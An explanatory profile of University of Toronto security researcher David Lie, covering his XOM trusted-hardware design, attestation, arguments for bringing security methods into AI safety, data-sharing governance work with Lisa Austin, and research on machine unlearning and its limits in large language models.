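# David Lie at the Schwartz Reisman Institute and his views on making deployed AI trustworthy

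## Lie's security research and his role at the institute

David Lie is a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto and the director of its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect society. He is a professor of electrical and computer engineering, with cross-appointments in computer science and law, and holds a Canada Research Chair in Secure and Reliable Systems. Lie thinks AI safety needs the skills and tools of computer security. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, including harm that nobody intended. Computer security is the study of how to keep a system working as intended while somebody is trying to make it fail.

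### The institute and Lie's posts in it

The institute dates from 2019, when business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the university $100 million, then the largest donation in its history. Its first director was Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, who wanted researchers from the sciences, social sciences and humanities to work on technology together, as Canadian Healthcare Technology reported in *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019).

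Lie joined the institute's research leadership team almost at its start, announcing the appointment in 2020 in a short post on his laboratory's website, *David Lie appointed to the Schwartz Reisman Research Leadership Team*. Hadfield stepped down as director in December 2023, and Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, filled in for six months. Lie took over on 1 July 2024 for a four-year term, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). Two AI safety researchers, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, took up new chairs at the institute on the same day. Both were also working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

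Lie's post about starting the job, *Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, went up in July 2024, and the institute's *Who We Are* page lists the two chairs as running from 2024 to 2029. One copy of the news, Bresge's *Professor David Lie named director of Schwartz Reisman Institute* on the engineering department's site, is mistakenly dated June 2023. Lie was still director on 31 August 2026, when the institute quoted him in that role in *Kaitlyn Regehr appointed as inaugural SRI Global Fellow*.

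### XOM: a processor that keeps secrets from its owner

The Schwartz Reisman Institute credits Lie with "seminal work that led to modern trusted execution processor architectures". A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data that even the machine's owner or operating system cannot read or alter. The work was XOM ("execute-only memory"), a processor design that Lie published with six co-authors while a doctoral student at Stanford.

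The original purpose was to stop piracy. Software companies wanted to sell programs that customers could run but not copy, and Lie, Thekkath and colleagues (2000), in *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software*, cited an industry estimate that piracy had cost $11 billion in 1998. The trouble is that a program sits in memory like any other data, and whoever controls the machine can read the memory. A key hidden in the software will sooner or later turn up. XOM's designers therefore put the secret in the chip, and the scheme runs like this:

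1. Every processor has its own private key, which never leaves the chip. Anyone may know the matching public key and use it to lock a message, but only the private key opens it.
2. The seller encrypts the program with a freshly chosen key, then encrypts that key with the public key of the customer's processor. On any other machine the program is useless.
3. When the program starts, a special instruction makes the processor unlock the program's key and store it in an internal table. From then on the processor decrypts each instruction as it fetches it.
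4. Inside the chip, data stay unencrypted for the sake of speed, but the hardware tags each value with its owner. A program that tries to read another program's values gets an error.
5. When data leave the chip for main memory, the processor encrypts them and attaches a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on both the contents and the address. If an attacker plants false data, or moves genuine data to a different place, the fingerprint no longer matches and the program halts.

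The remaining difficulty is the operating system. It shares the machine among programs, so it must be able to stop one mid-calculation, store its working values and restore them later. Normally this means it can read everything. In XOM, the processor encrypts the values before the operating system stores them and checks them when they return, so the operating system can move them without being able to read them.

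Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz (2003), in *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware*, tried this on IRIX, a commercial operating system. They had to modify about 1,900 lines in roughly 20 files. Their two test applications, a music player and a library of cryptographic functions, generally slowed down by less than 5%. They measured the slowdown in a simulator because nobody had built a XOM chip.

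Lie and his colleagues acknowledged gaps in the design. It gave no strong protection against replay, in which an attacker records an old but valid value from memory and feeds it back later. The 2003 version prevented replay of values that the operating system sets aside, but left programs to guard their own data in main memory. Someone watching the memory traffic could also learn which addresses a program used, and a hostile operating system could refuse to run the program.

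XOM's influence on modern hardware is harder to establish. The claim that modern hardware descends from XOM comes from the institute Lie directs, and he and his co-authors acknowledged related proposals by other researchers. Still, XOM's main parts (a key in the chip, encrypted memory, and an operating system denied access to the program's data) are also the main parts of the trusted execution environments now on sale, and Lie's group had developed the idea into a running operating system by 2003.

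### What attestation proves

This hardware is useful for checking on a distant AI system because it provides attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that lets a remote party verify which program is running on it. In the industry schemes of the early 2000s, the hardware computed a hash of the software on the machine and signed it, and the remote party compared the result with the hash it expected. In XOM, as Lie and colleagues explained, a program can attest for itself by signing a challenge from the remote party with a key stored inside its own encrypted code. Only the right processor could have decrypted the program and reached the key, so a correct signature authenticates both the program and the chip.

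Current systems mostly sign a hash. For the customer of a cloud service, this means the hardware can produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted to run (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

Attestation proves only which model is running. Suppose a bank tells a regulator that it decides on loans with a particular model. Attestation can show that the bank is running that model and has not swapped in another, but it is just as valid if the model treats some applicants unfairly. Somebody still has to audit the model by examining how it behaves against a stated standard. Attestation can then show that the audited model is the one serving customers. Without it, an auditor who examined a system in March has only the bank's word that the same system is running in June.

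The signature is also trustworthy only if the key behind it stays secret. Researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat the main chipmakers' current protections and in some cases extract the attestation keys, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). A customer who relies on attestation therefore also relies on whoever guards the data centre.

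### The argument for security methods in AI safety

Lie told an interviewer for *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, the University of Toronto's announcement of his appointment, that more powerful AI systems may do, or already do, things "that we didn't anticipate or expect". He said that bringing "cybersecurity skills, thinking and tools" into the discussion of AI safety would therefore be "absolutely critical to solving the problem".

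In the article's paraphrase, the step missing between the two sentences is that Lie's decades in security have prepared him for a problem that requires researchers to anticipate the unexpected and adapt to it. The full argument is that capable AI does things its makers did not expect, that security researchers know how to deal with systems that behave unexpectedly, and that their methods therefore belong in AI safety.

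The claim about AI is largely sound. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it on data and find out afterwards what it can do, so they should expect some surprises. Some surprises are harmless, such as a model turning out to be good at translating Welsh, so Lie needs the stronger claim that some will be harmful and that testing will miss some of those. He did not argue for this in the interview, but it is a fair assumption about systems that take in almost any text, since no set of tests can cover every input.

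Security researchers typically ask what a hostile party could make a system do, where an ordinary engineer might ask how it behaves on a normal day. Lie's work on XOM is an example. In *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, Lie, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) checked the XOM design with a model checker, a tool that works through the states a system can reach. They specified an ideal version of the machine, which runs a single user program without interference, and an actual version in which the operating system is an adversary. Tampering was possible wherever the two versions could differ. Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz later summarised that even a malicious operating system could extract only a limited amount of information, and that its only remaining major attack was to deny service.

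This worked without anyone having to think of each attack in advance, and in that sense security research does have a method for the unexpected. But the model checker needed an ideal version to compare the real system with. Lie and his co-authors could provide one because they could state exactly what an untampered program looks like. A chatbot that answers medical questions has no such specification, because no one can write down the right answer to everything a patient might ask. So the most rigorous tool in Lie's early work applies well to the hardware and software around an AI model, but much less well to what the model does.

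Containment carries over better to AI. XOM's designers assumed that the operating system might be hostile and still got useful work out of it. The people who deploy an AI model can similarly limit what it may access, record what it does, and check its actions before they take effect, all without understanding how the model works inside. But an AI assistant, unlike an operating system, needs to see the data it works on. To answer somebody's email, it has to read the email and probably send some as well. XOM could hide everything from the operating system, whereas the people deploying an assistant have to decide, case by case, how much it may see and do.

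It is also somewhat unclear which problem security expertise is meant to solve. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement, Monique Crichlow, the institute's executive director, welcomed Lie's skill in protecting advanced computing from malicious attacks, data breaches and unauthorised access. That means protecting AI systems from people, which is ordinary security work on a new kind of target. Lie, however, was talking about AI systems that surprise their own makers, possibly with no attacker involved. An engineer can usually find and patch the faulty lines of code behind a bug that an attacker exploits, but there may be no such lines to find when a model has learned bad behaviour in training.

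Security methods belong in AI safety, and "absolutely critical" is a defensible description of containment and outside testing. Nicolas Papernot, a colleague of Lie's at Toronto, wants independent researchers to be able to probe powerful models before attackers do, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026). Security researchers have tested ordinary software this way for decades. Lie never claimed that such methods would be enough by themselves, and the appointments made alongside his also suggest that they are not. Grosse works on aligning AI systems (getting them to pursue what people want), and Duvenaud works on testing them for dangerous capabilities.

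### Working across disciplines

Lie argued for bringing in other fields before he became interested in AI safety as director. In his 2020 post he wrote that computer security was no longer just about protecting databases. Data breaches now cause large financial losses and expose people's private lives, and foreign governments seem to be behind some attacks, which makes them a political and military matter. In the 2024 interview he said more generally that disciplines, like people, accomplish more together than alone. The 2020 argument is better because it gives a reason. A technical failure does much of its damage outside the technical world, and engineers cannot repair that damage by themselves.

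Lie has worked for years with the law professor Lisa Austin on data governance, and he sits on a federal advisory group on safe and secure AI. In *My Thoughts After the United Nations Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace*, Lie (2025) wrote that science and engineering degrees should include responsible and ethical development, and pointed to the institute's own programme for teaching ethics to engineers.

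In October 2025, Lie moderated a panel on digital transnational repression, governments' use of digital tools to watch, threaten or silence people beyond their borders. The institute ran the panel with Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, a unit of Canada's foreign ministry. Lie (2025) wrote in *Highlights on Panel on Digital Transational Repression in the Age of AI* that the audience included analysts from the G7 countries, researchers, officials and civil society groups. The speakers discussed how governments use AI for surveillance and control, and the implications for national security and human rights.

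Lie's account of the panel discussion contains no findings, but the topic fits his argument. A security engineer can make an exile's phone harder to break into, but other people have to work out which government is behind the threats, or what the host country can lawfully do when the target's relatives still live under that government.

### Coleman's white paper on trust

The institute has also published a white paper on trust between people and AI, led by Beth Coleman, a professor of data and cities. She runs the institute's working group on the subject, which has 65 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The paper's central claim is that reliable performance alone is not enough to earn trust. In the group's account, trust in AI also depends on confidence in the institutions that deploy and oversee it, on who is responsible when it fails, and on people's past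 experience of technology and authority. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* page, the paper maps how different disciplines understand trust and sets out six principles for how people build, keep and lose it. The institute's *What's Happening* page describes the paper as treating trust as a challenge for many disciplines, "not just a technical one".

Lie, the institute's director, wants more cybersecurity in AI safety. His claim that security methods are necessary is compatible with Coleman's claim that technical performance is insufficient, and his remarks about other disciplines put him close to her position.

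Security engineers and Coleman's group use the word "trust" differently, and this difference matters more than any disagreement about the role of engineers. In security, a trusted component is one whose failure can compromise the whole system, so a good design has as few of them as possible. XOM reduced the number to one, the processor. Coleman's group studies how people come to rely on a system and the organisation behind it, and considers that reliance worth building where both deserve it. A security engineer tries to make trust unnecessary but can never fully succeed. Someone who accepts an attestation no longer has to take the operator's word about which code is running, but still has to trust the chipmaker that put the key in the processor, the guards at the data centre and the auditor who examined the code.

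## Data sharing and Toronto's proposed data trust: work with Lisa Austin

Lisa Austin holds a chair in law and technology at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law. Her work with Lie deals with a practical problem in privacy law, which is that outsiders can rarely check whether companies and governments keep their promises about personal data.

### AppTrans: comparing apps with their privacy policies

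Their project AppTrans, partly funded by Canada's privacy commissioner, dealt with a fairly simple case, the Android phone app. *Towards Dynamic Transparency* (Austin and Lie, 2018) describes a prototype that checks what an app does or could do with personal data against what the developer discloses in the privacy policy, and flags any mismatch. Austin and Lie built it to show that regulators could have such a tool, and did not intend it for wide use.

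Sun (2018) explains the method in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Android Privacy Policies*, a thesis that Lie supervised. One program searches the app's code, without running it, for a path from a function that reads data such as the phone's location to a function that sends data over the internet. A text classifier predicts whether the privacy policy discloses that collection. Sun trained the classifier on labels from paid online workers, who agreed with an expert on 32 of 35 test labels. Each worker's label cost about 2 cents, compared with an estimated $2.74 for a lawyer's.

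Sun applied this to apps from October 2014. The app's privacy policy did not disclose the collection in 53.7% of 404 cases involving location, 61.7% of 334 involving device identifiers and 63.2% of 19 involving contacts. The project's headline figure of 59.5% is the plain average of those three percentages, which gives the 19 contacts cases as much weight as the 404 location cases. Pooling all the cases gives about 57%, which is still more than half.

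The result needs careful wording because the sample included only apps that code analysis had already shown to send personal data. Lie wrote in *OPC project report on Android Application Transparency posted* that over half of Android applications don't adhere to their policies, which is broader than the evidence supports. Sun also expected regulators to confirm suspicious cases by hand. Most developers were probably not lying, since about 87% of the mismatches involved advertising, analytics or other outside code built into their apps.

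AppTrans works because anyone can download an app and examine its code. Once data reach a company's servers, outsiders can't see how they are handled, and the company may share the data with others. Austin and Lie turned to that problem next.

### Why removing names fails

The usual way to share data safely is to remove whatever identifies people and release the rest. Austin and Lie (2019), in *Safe Sharing Sites*, call this a flawed strategy. It is legally attractive because most data protection law covers only information that can identify someone, so an organisation that de-identifies its data avoids most of the rules.

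Ordinary facts can identify people when combined. If a health dataset has only one 28-year-old woman with a broken leg, anyone who knows her can find her row and read the rest of it. Researchers have re-identified people in "anonymous" data from Netflix, AOL and the Australian health system. Austin and Lie cite a study of phone locations in which 95% of the people were unique in the data.

Statisticians have defences, but each makes the data less accurate. One is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of identifying traits to appear in at least *k* rows. With *k* = 3, there must be at least three such women with broken legs. The publisher meets this requirement by deleting or blurring details, for example by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, but this hides rare conditions. The more columns a dataset has, the more detail the publisher must remove.

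Differential privacy adds random error to a database's answers. Suppose a database blocks questions about whether a named man has HIV. An attacker could still ask how many people have HIV, then how many people without that name have it, and subtract. Random error in both counts makes the difference unreliable. In the standard definition, a method of answering questions has privacy loss ε if adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For a simple head count, the usual error averages 1/ε, so at ε = 1 the answer is off by about one person. Privacy losses add up across questions, so if a total ε of 1 is split evenly among 100 counts, each gets an ε of 0.01 and is off by about 100 people on average.

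Public release worsens the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the publisher cannot know who will use the data, for what purpose, or what other datasets will exist in ten years to match them against. Even perfect anonymity would not prevent every harm, since an insurer could use anonymous data to raise prices across a poor neighbourhood without identifying any resident.

Organisations that share data privately tend to rely on contracts instead, and Austin and Lie cite Facebook as a cautionary example. Facebook's terms restricted what app developers could do with users' data and allowed the company to audit the developers. Data on as many as 87 million users still reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000, partly for failing to check the developers adequately. A right to audit does little to protect data if nobody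 uses it, and a contract between two companies doesn't let a regulator see what either is doing.

### What a safe sharing site consists of

Austin and Lie proposed the safe sharing site, a controlled setting in which people can analyse data under technical and legal safeguards. Instead of receiving the data, as is normal, the analyst sends a program to run inside the site, and only the results come out. The site belongs to neither party. Statistics Canada already runs secure centres where approved researchers work with detailed census records, but those centres provide only one agency's data under one statute. Austin and Lie wanted something that any two organisations could use, under whatever law applies to them.

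Technology has to ensure that the analyst never sees the raw data, that harmful programs do not run, and that the site keeps a record an auditor can examine. It may also offer narrower assurances, such as proof that a program did not use people's ethnicity.

The law has to settle questions of permission, such as whether the organisation was entitled to collect and share the data, whether it needed consent, and who may audit the site and when. Austin and Lie leave these questions to each jurisdiction. For instance, they expect local law to decide whether an auditor may see trade secrets in an analyst's program.

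A registry joins the two halves. Each time data are shared, it records the legal authority the data holder claims, the jurisdiction of the data, who is using them and for what purpose. Nobody certifies the claim when it is entered, so a data holder could enter an invalid one. But a regulator can find the claim and challenge it, and could use software to search thousands of entries for suspicious ones.

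The site can also give more accurate answers than a public release. Because the operator knows the question in advance, it can add only the noise needed to protect one count rather than a hundred. This works only if the operator tracks everything it has released from the same records, since answering one question from each of ten researchers can reveal as much as answering ten from one researcher.

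### An example: a city's movement data

Suppose a city holds a month of phone-location records, and a researcher wants to know how many people travel from one suburb to a hospital after the buses stop. Austin and Lie do not discuss this case, but under their design it would go roughly like this:

1. **The city registers its claim.** It enters the law that it thinks allows the sharing. The privacy commissioner can read the entry and investigate. At this point nobody has checked whether the city should have collected the records at all.
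2. **The researcher writes a program.** The city supplies a description of the dataset, or a de-identified version to practise on. The researcher can check that the program works, but has to take the city's word that the real records are complete.
3. **The site vets the program.** It should reject anything that would print out individual journeys. The city can also demand an assurance that the program does not work out who visits a mosque or an abortion clinic. How good that assurance is depends, as Austin and Lie admit, on the state of technical research.
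4. **The program runs on the raw records.** The researcher sees none of them. The operator might, unless the hardware prevents it. A trusted execution environment with attestation would let the city check which program is running, though Austin and Lie leave the choice of technology open.
5. **The answer leaves the site.** The operator can check that it is a single number with suitable noise. If the researcher had trained an AI model instead, this check would be much harder, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model.
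6. **An auditor looks back.** Anyone with legal authority to audit can compare the program that ran with the purpose in the registry. What the researcher does with the number afterwards is beyond the site's reach.

Residents whose journeys are in the data may be unable to check the registry themselves, and would then have to rely on the commissioner to do it. Austin and Lie call the registry "public" only in the sense that it serves public regulation, and each jurisdiction decides who may read it.

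### How it would work under different laws

Austin and Lie test the design on three kinds of sharing that come under quite different rules.

Online advertising falls under data protection law. When someone opens a web page, an exchange may broadcast details about them, sometimes including income bracket, religion or sexual orientation, to many companies that might bid to show an advertisement. No technical measure stops losing bidders from keeping these details. In a safe sharing site, each bidder would submit a bidding program and learn only whether it had won. Some information would still get out, because a click puts the person in direct contact with the advertiser. If the advertiser's program bids only on people in debt, the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks is in debt.

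Police searches fall under criminal and constitutional law. Detectives investigating a string of robberies may ask for the records of every phone near each scene, a request that covers thousands of innocent people. Cryptographers have designed ways to compare such lists in encrypted form and reveal only the phones that appear on all of them. Austin and Lie would run the comparison in the site and let each country decide what warrant the police need. This is probably their strongest example, because the police want a short list and have no legitimate use for the other records.

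Their third example is British Columbia's lawsuit against tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. Philip Morris wanted the province's health databases, with names removed, to test the province's calculations. The province offered access through a Statistics Canada centre. Philip Morris refused, objecting among other things that Statistics Canada could vet what left the centre and would keep an audit trail that the province could obtain. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company on the wording of the statute, without settling the wider question of fairness. A site independent of both sides would resolve the complaint about who is in charge, but not the one about the audit trail. A safe sharing site also keeps an audit trail, and a court would still have to decide whether the opposing side may read it.

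### Sidewalk Labs and the Urban Data Trust

A Toronto redevelopment project prompted the article. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition to redevelop Quayside, a 12-acre district on the city's waterfront, with the public agency Waterfront Toronto. Botero Arcila (2025), in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, describes it as the largest smart-city project planned in North America or Europe, and the most notable smart-city failure so far. Cameras and sensors would have recorded traffic, cycling and even energy use in private homes, according to *Designing data trusts*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*. Sidewalk Labs said the data would make services such as transit and waste collection more efficient.

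Sidewalk Labs invented the category "urban data" for information collected in places where meaningful consent is hard to get, such as a street corner. It proposed to put up signs where sensors were in use, but people who objected could only walk away.

Sidewalk Labs proposed a data trust to oversee all this, a body that decides, on behalf of the people or the public concerned, who may collect and use data. Its head, Dan Doctoroff, told a parliamentary committee that anyone wanting to use urban data, including his own company, would have to apply to the trust, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The later version, called the Urban Data Trust, would have been a non-profit body with a chief data officer. It would have drawn up a charter and signed contracts with everyone who collected data in the district, and it might eventually have become a public agency.

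Sidewalk Labs left the project three years after winning it, citing economic uncertainty and Toronto's volatile property market. National Magazine reports that even supporters attributed the withdrawal mainly to unease over personal data, but it doesn't name them. The data trust probably wasn't the immediate cause, because it had already been rejected when the company withdrew. Public distrust and a worsening economy could easily both have contributed, and the published evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

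Austin and Lie (2021) argue in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments* that the proposed trust failed as a model partly because it was incoherent. Sidewalk Labs had not made clear what problem the trust was meant to solve, how anyone would hold it to account, or how it fitted with existing data protection law.

The incoherence is easiest to see in the plan for open access. To answer the charge that it was building a monopoly, Sidewalk Labs promised to make de-identified data open to everyone by default. Yet it also wanted the trust to review collection and use, because data can cause harm even when they don't identify anyone. Austin and Lie pointed out that this reason applies equally to disclosure. If the trust vets each sensor but lets anyone download the data, it gives up control where control matters most.

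The legal problem was just as serious, because a private non-profit like the trust would have fallen outside both the federal privacy law for the private sector and Ontario's privacy law for public bodies. Austin and Lie wrote that the plan put the trust "entirely outside of the public regulatory framework for privacy protection". The trust's power would have rested on contracts, which had failed at Facebook.

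In 2019 Lie and Austin had been more hopeful about data trusts in general. They suggested that a trust could decide who may use the data, and a safe sharing site could carry out the decision without releasing the records. This would have resolved the contradiction over open access, but not the problem of who designed the trust. Centre for Free Expression (2019), a critique from a Toronto university centre, objected that the vendor was defining the terms and proposing the rules for its own business.

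### Excessive collection and the site's operator

Good controls can make bad data collection look acceptable. The Centre for Free Expression's *What Is a Data Trust* (2019) compared talk of a data trust to a magician's misdirection, because while citizens argued over who would govern the data, they weren't asking about the rest of the deal. A safe sharing site could have the same effect. A city council that would object to tracking every phone downtown might agree to it once an engineer explained that no researcher would ever see the raw records.

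Austin and Lie come closest to a reply when they discuss advertising. They say that they don't endorse targeted advertising, that a safe sharing site is a better way to do it if the practice exists and is accepted, and that the site doesn't settle questions of consent. This is honest, but it doesn't answer the objection that the safeguard helps get the practice accepted. The registry has the same gap. It records acts of sharing, so a city that collects everything and shares nothing would never appear in it. Before the site has any role, someone has to ask whether the sensors should be there, and in Toronto mostly the project's opponents asked.

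Austin and Lie acknowledge that the site's operator holds sensitive data from other organisations, and that "technological solutions alone cannot address all problems of potential misuse" by that operator. A break-in would also do more damage if several organisations kept their data in one place. Hardware of the kind Lie helped to develop could stop the operator from reading the records, but the operator would still decide which programs to allow and which results to release.

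Their answer is a legal framework of liability for misuse, technical standards, and a regulator to enforce both. They consider giving the job to existing privacy regulators, much as Toronto's Board of Trade had proposed a data hub run by the public library under Ontario's privacy commissioner. They prefer separate regulation because privacy law deals with individuals, and much of the harm they worry about falls on groups. Organisations could then meet some of their legal duties by using a certified site. They also mention, without adopting it, a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, Lie's predecessor as the institute's director, that governments set the goals and license private regulators to write the detailed rules.

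That is a reasonable answer, but a certified operator, an independent regulator and a standardised registry make the proposal more expensive. Austin and Lie worry that safe sharing could become affordable only to companies. A university researcher studying night buses might then find the city's data harder to get than before.

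## Deleting a person's data from a trained model

A safe sharing site controls who may use data, but people sometimes change their minds after a company has trained a model on their records. Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR and section 1798.105 of California's consumer privacy law let people ask a business to delete data about them. *Machine Unlearning*, an article by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, gives both as reasons for lawyers to take an interest in trained models. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but the model may have memorised the row and could reveal it later.

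*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), which Lie wrote with seven co-authors, including Nicolas Papernot, proposed a way to train models so that deleting data later takes less computation. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it is as if it had never been trained on chosen data. In a poster about the work, Bourtoule and colleagues listed a lack of synergy between legal and technical experts as part of their motivation. Their legal references are slightly imprecise. They count Canada's federal privacy law among those with a right to be forgotten, but cite only a 2018 announcement that the privacy commissioner was asking a court to rule on the question.

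### Why a model can't just drop a record

During training, a program feeds the model small batches of records and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after each batch. Each adjustment builds on the previous ones, so a record in an early batch affects all the later adjustments. Nobody has an efficient way to calculate that influence, so nobody can subtract it. Comparing the model with one trained without the record doesn't isolate the record's influence either, because training is partly random and two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

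Bourtoule and colleagues therefore defined unlearning to mean that training on a record and then deleting it must produce the same distribution of possible models as never training on it. Retraining from scratch meets this definition, but the company pays for a full training run each time. Differential privacy is not a substitute, because it only limits each person's influence on the model. Removing that influence entirely would require ε = 0, and a model trained that way would learn nothing.

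A looser, probabilistic definition of deletion would have made the problem easier to solve, but Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020) explained in *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* that non-experts find a probabilistic guarantee hard to grasp and that it may not satisfy every regulator.

### How SISA training works

The method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Suppose a company has 100,000 customer records. It splits them into 20 shards of 5,000 and each shard into 5 slices of 1,000. For each shard, it trains a model on the first slice and saves a copy, called a checkpoint. It then continues training the model on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and keeps adding slices until the model has trained on all five. The company shares nothing between the 20 models during training. To classify a new customer, it runs all 20 and takes the majority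 vote of their predictions.

Now a customer whose record is in the fourth slice of one shard asks for deletion. The company goes back to the checkpoint it saved after slice 3, before the model trained on that record. It deletes the record and repeats the last two stages, on 3,999 and then 4,999 records. The other 19 models stay as they are. With a single model, the company would have had to retrain on all 99,999 remaining records.

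The saving is larger than it appears from those numbers, because training normally goes through the data many times. Bourtoule and colleagues set the number of passes so that all the stages together take as long as ordinary training on the shard. With five slices, each stage gets a third of the usual passes, so the two repeated stages take about as much computation as ordinary training on 3,000 records. Full retraining would take about 33 times as much computation as this deletion.

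Most of the gain comes from the shards, which account for a factor of 20. Slicing helps only if the record was in a later slice, because deleting a record from the first slice means repeating all five stages. On average across all positions, slicing speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times, no matter how thin the slices are.

### The 2019 results

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices, handling each set of deletions as one batch. They counted the records that had to go through training again, after checking that training time rises in proportion to the number of records.

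| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The number of deletions, rather than the difficulty of the tasks, explains most of the fall in SISA's speed-ups. The chance that *K* random deletions all miss a given shard is (1 − 1/20)^*K*. On average, 8 deletions hit about 7 of the 20 shards, 18 hit about 12, and 39 hit about 17. After 60 deletions, only about one shard is untouched, which fits the finding that the gains disappear above three requests per shard.

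Whether this matters depends on how many people ask for their data to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues relied on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which suggested that requests would affect around one record in a million. But those requests were to remove search results, and people may feel differently about a model trained on their medical records.

The accuracy loss depends on the task. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per category, and splitting them 20 ways leaves each model with about 64. The 19.45 points refer to how often the right answer was among the model's top five guesses. Averaging the models' confidence scores, instead of counting votes, reduced the average loss from 16.14 points to 11.77.

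Starting from a model already trained on public data helped much more. In a test with 10 shards and a different set of pictures, the loss on the same measure fell below 1 point. But SISA then covers only the later training, so it doesn't help people whose data went into the public model. Bourtoule and colleagues had criticised a rival method for relying on public pretraining with no guarantee for that data, and the same criticism applies to their own remedy.

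Splitting the data into 20 shards of 50 slices each means keeping about 1,000 checkpoints, but storage still cost less than training. Disk space was two to six cents per gigabyte a month at the time, while renting a processor for training started at 25 cents an hour.

### Large language models

SISA is poorly suited to the models behind today's chatbots. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says such approaches are rarely practical for these models because they require special training pipelines and extra storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that the developer must train a separate model for every shard and run all of them for each answer, and that the combined model gets worse as the number of shards increases.

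SISA saves the most computation when each person's data is in one shard. But a language model may have trained on 60 web pages that mention the same person. If those pages are spread over 20 shards, deleting that person's data takes as much computation as 60 separate requests.

Developers of unlearning methods for language models therefore mostly adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. In a common test called TOFU, researchers train a model on biographies of 200 invented authors, try to make it forget some of them, and then ask about those. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied four such methods to a small model. Several scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure of forgetting. But when a second model kept rewording the questions, the supposedly deleted facts appeared in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with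 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. These percentages are approximate because the automated judge counted partial leaks and agreed with human checkers in only seven of ten cases. Even so, the methods clearly gave little protection against repeated rewording.

Asking the same question repeatedly can extract deleted data as well as a clever prompt can. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary. If a model reveals a fact in 1% of its answers, someone who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of seeing it at least once. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that almost all existing deletion methods leak more as the number of attempts rises. Their own method, which repeatedly looks for the worst leaks and trains against them, leaked almost nothing on TOFU even after 128 attempts.

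One of their examples shows why such tests need a comparison. They wanted to remove a news article that gave the new number of a Polish bus route, and they tested for it by asking for the number. A model retrained without the article still gave the right number in at least one of its 64 answers, possibly by guessing.

Companies often store a model's parameters at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes how this can bring back text that seemed to be gone. The paper's method largely prevents that, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports further improvement. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that nearly eliminates leaks on one version of TOFU, but the results get worse if someone trains the model on the deleted data again. That test is harsh,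 since any model can learn a fact from training on it.

Deletion methods are improving quickly, but for now, a company that says it has removed someone's data from a large language model has probably only made the information harder to get out, unless it retrained the model without the data.

### Why the finished model can't prove deletion

If a model outputs the deleted record when questioned, the deletion failed. Failing to get the record doesn't prove that deletion worked, because the questioner may just not have found the right question.

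Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a more systematic test. They take a set of candidate batches, train a model on a random half of them, apply the unlearning method to that half, and then try to tell from the finished model which half it was. If unlearning works, their guesses should be no better than chance. Their success rate over many runs gives a minimum value for ε, which here limits how far the result can differ from a model retrained without the deleted data. This minimum was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often exceeded 50 for methods without one, including some of the simplest techniques for language models. An ε of 50 offers practically no protection, because it allows the odds to differ by a factor of e^50.

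This tests the method. It needs repeated training runs on data the auditor chooses, so it can expose a bad method but can't show whether a company applied a good one to a particular person's record.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this limit is fundamental. Papernot is an author again, but Lie is not. They start from the fact that each training step calculates a parameter change for every record in a batch and applies the average. Large batches tend to have similar averages. The probability that a batch's average is more than a distance *d* from the overall mean is at most σ²/(*bd*²), where *b* is the number of records in the batch and σ² measures how much the changes for single records vary. So for a batch that contains the deleted record, there is often another batch without it that changes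 the parameters in almost the same way.

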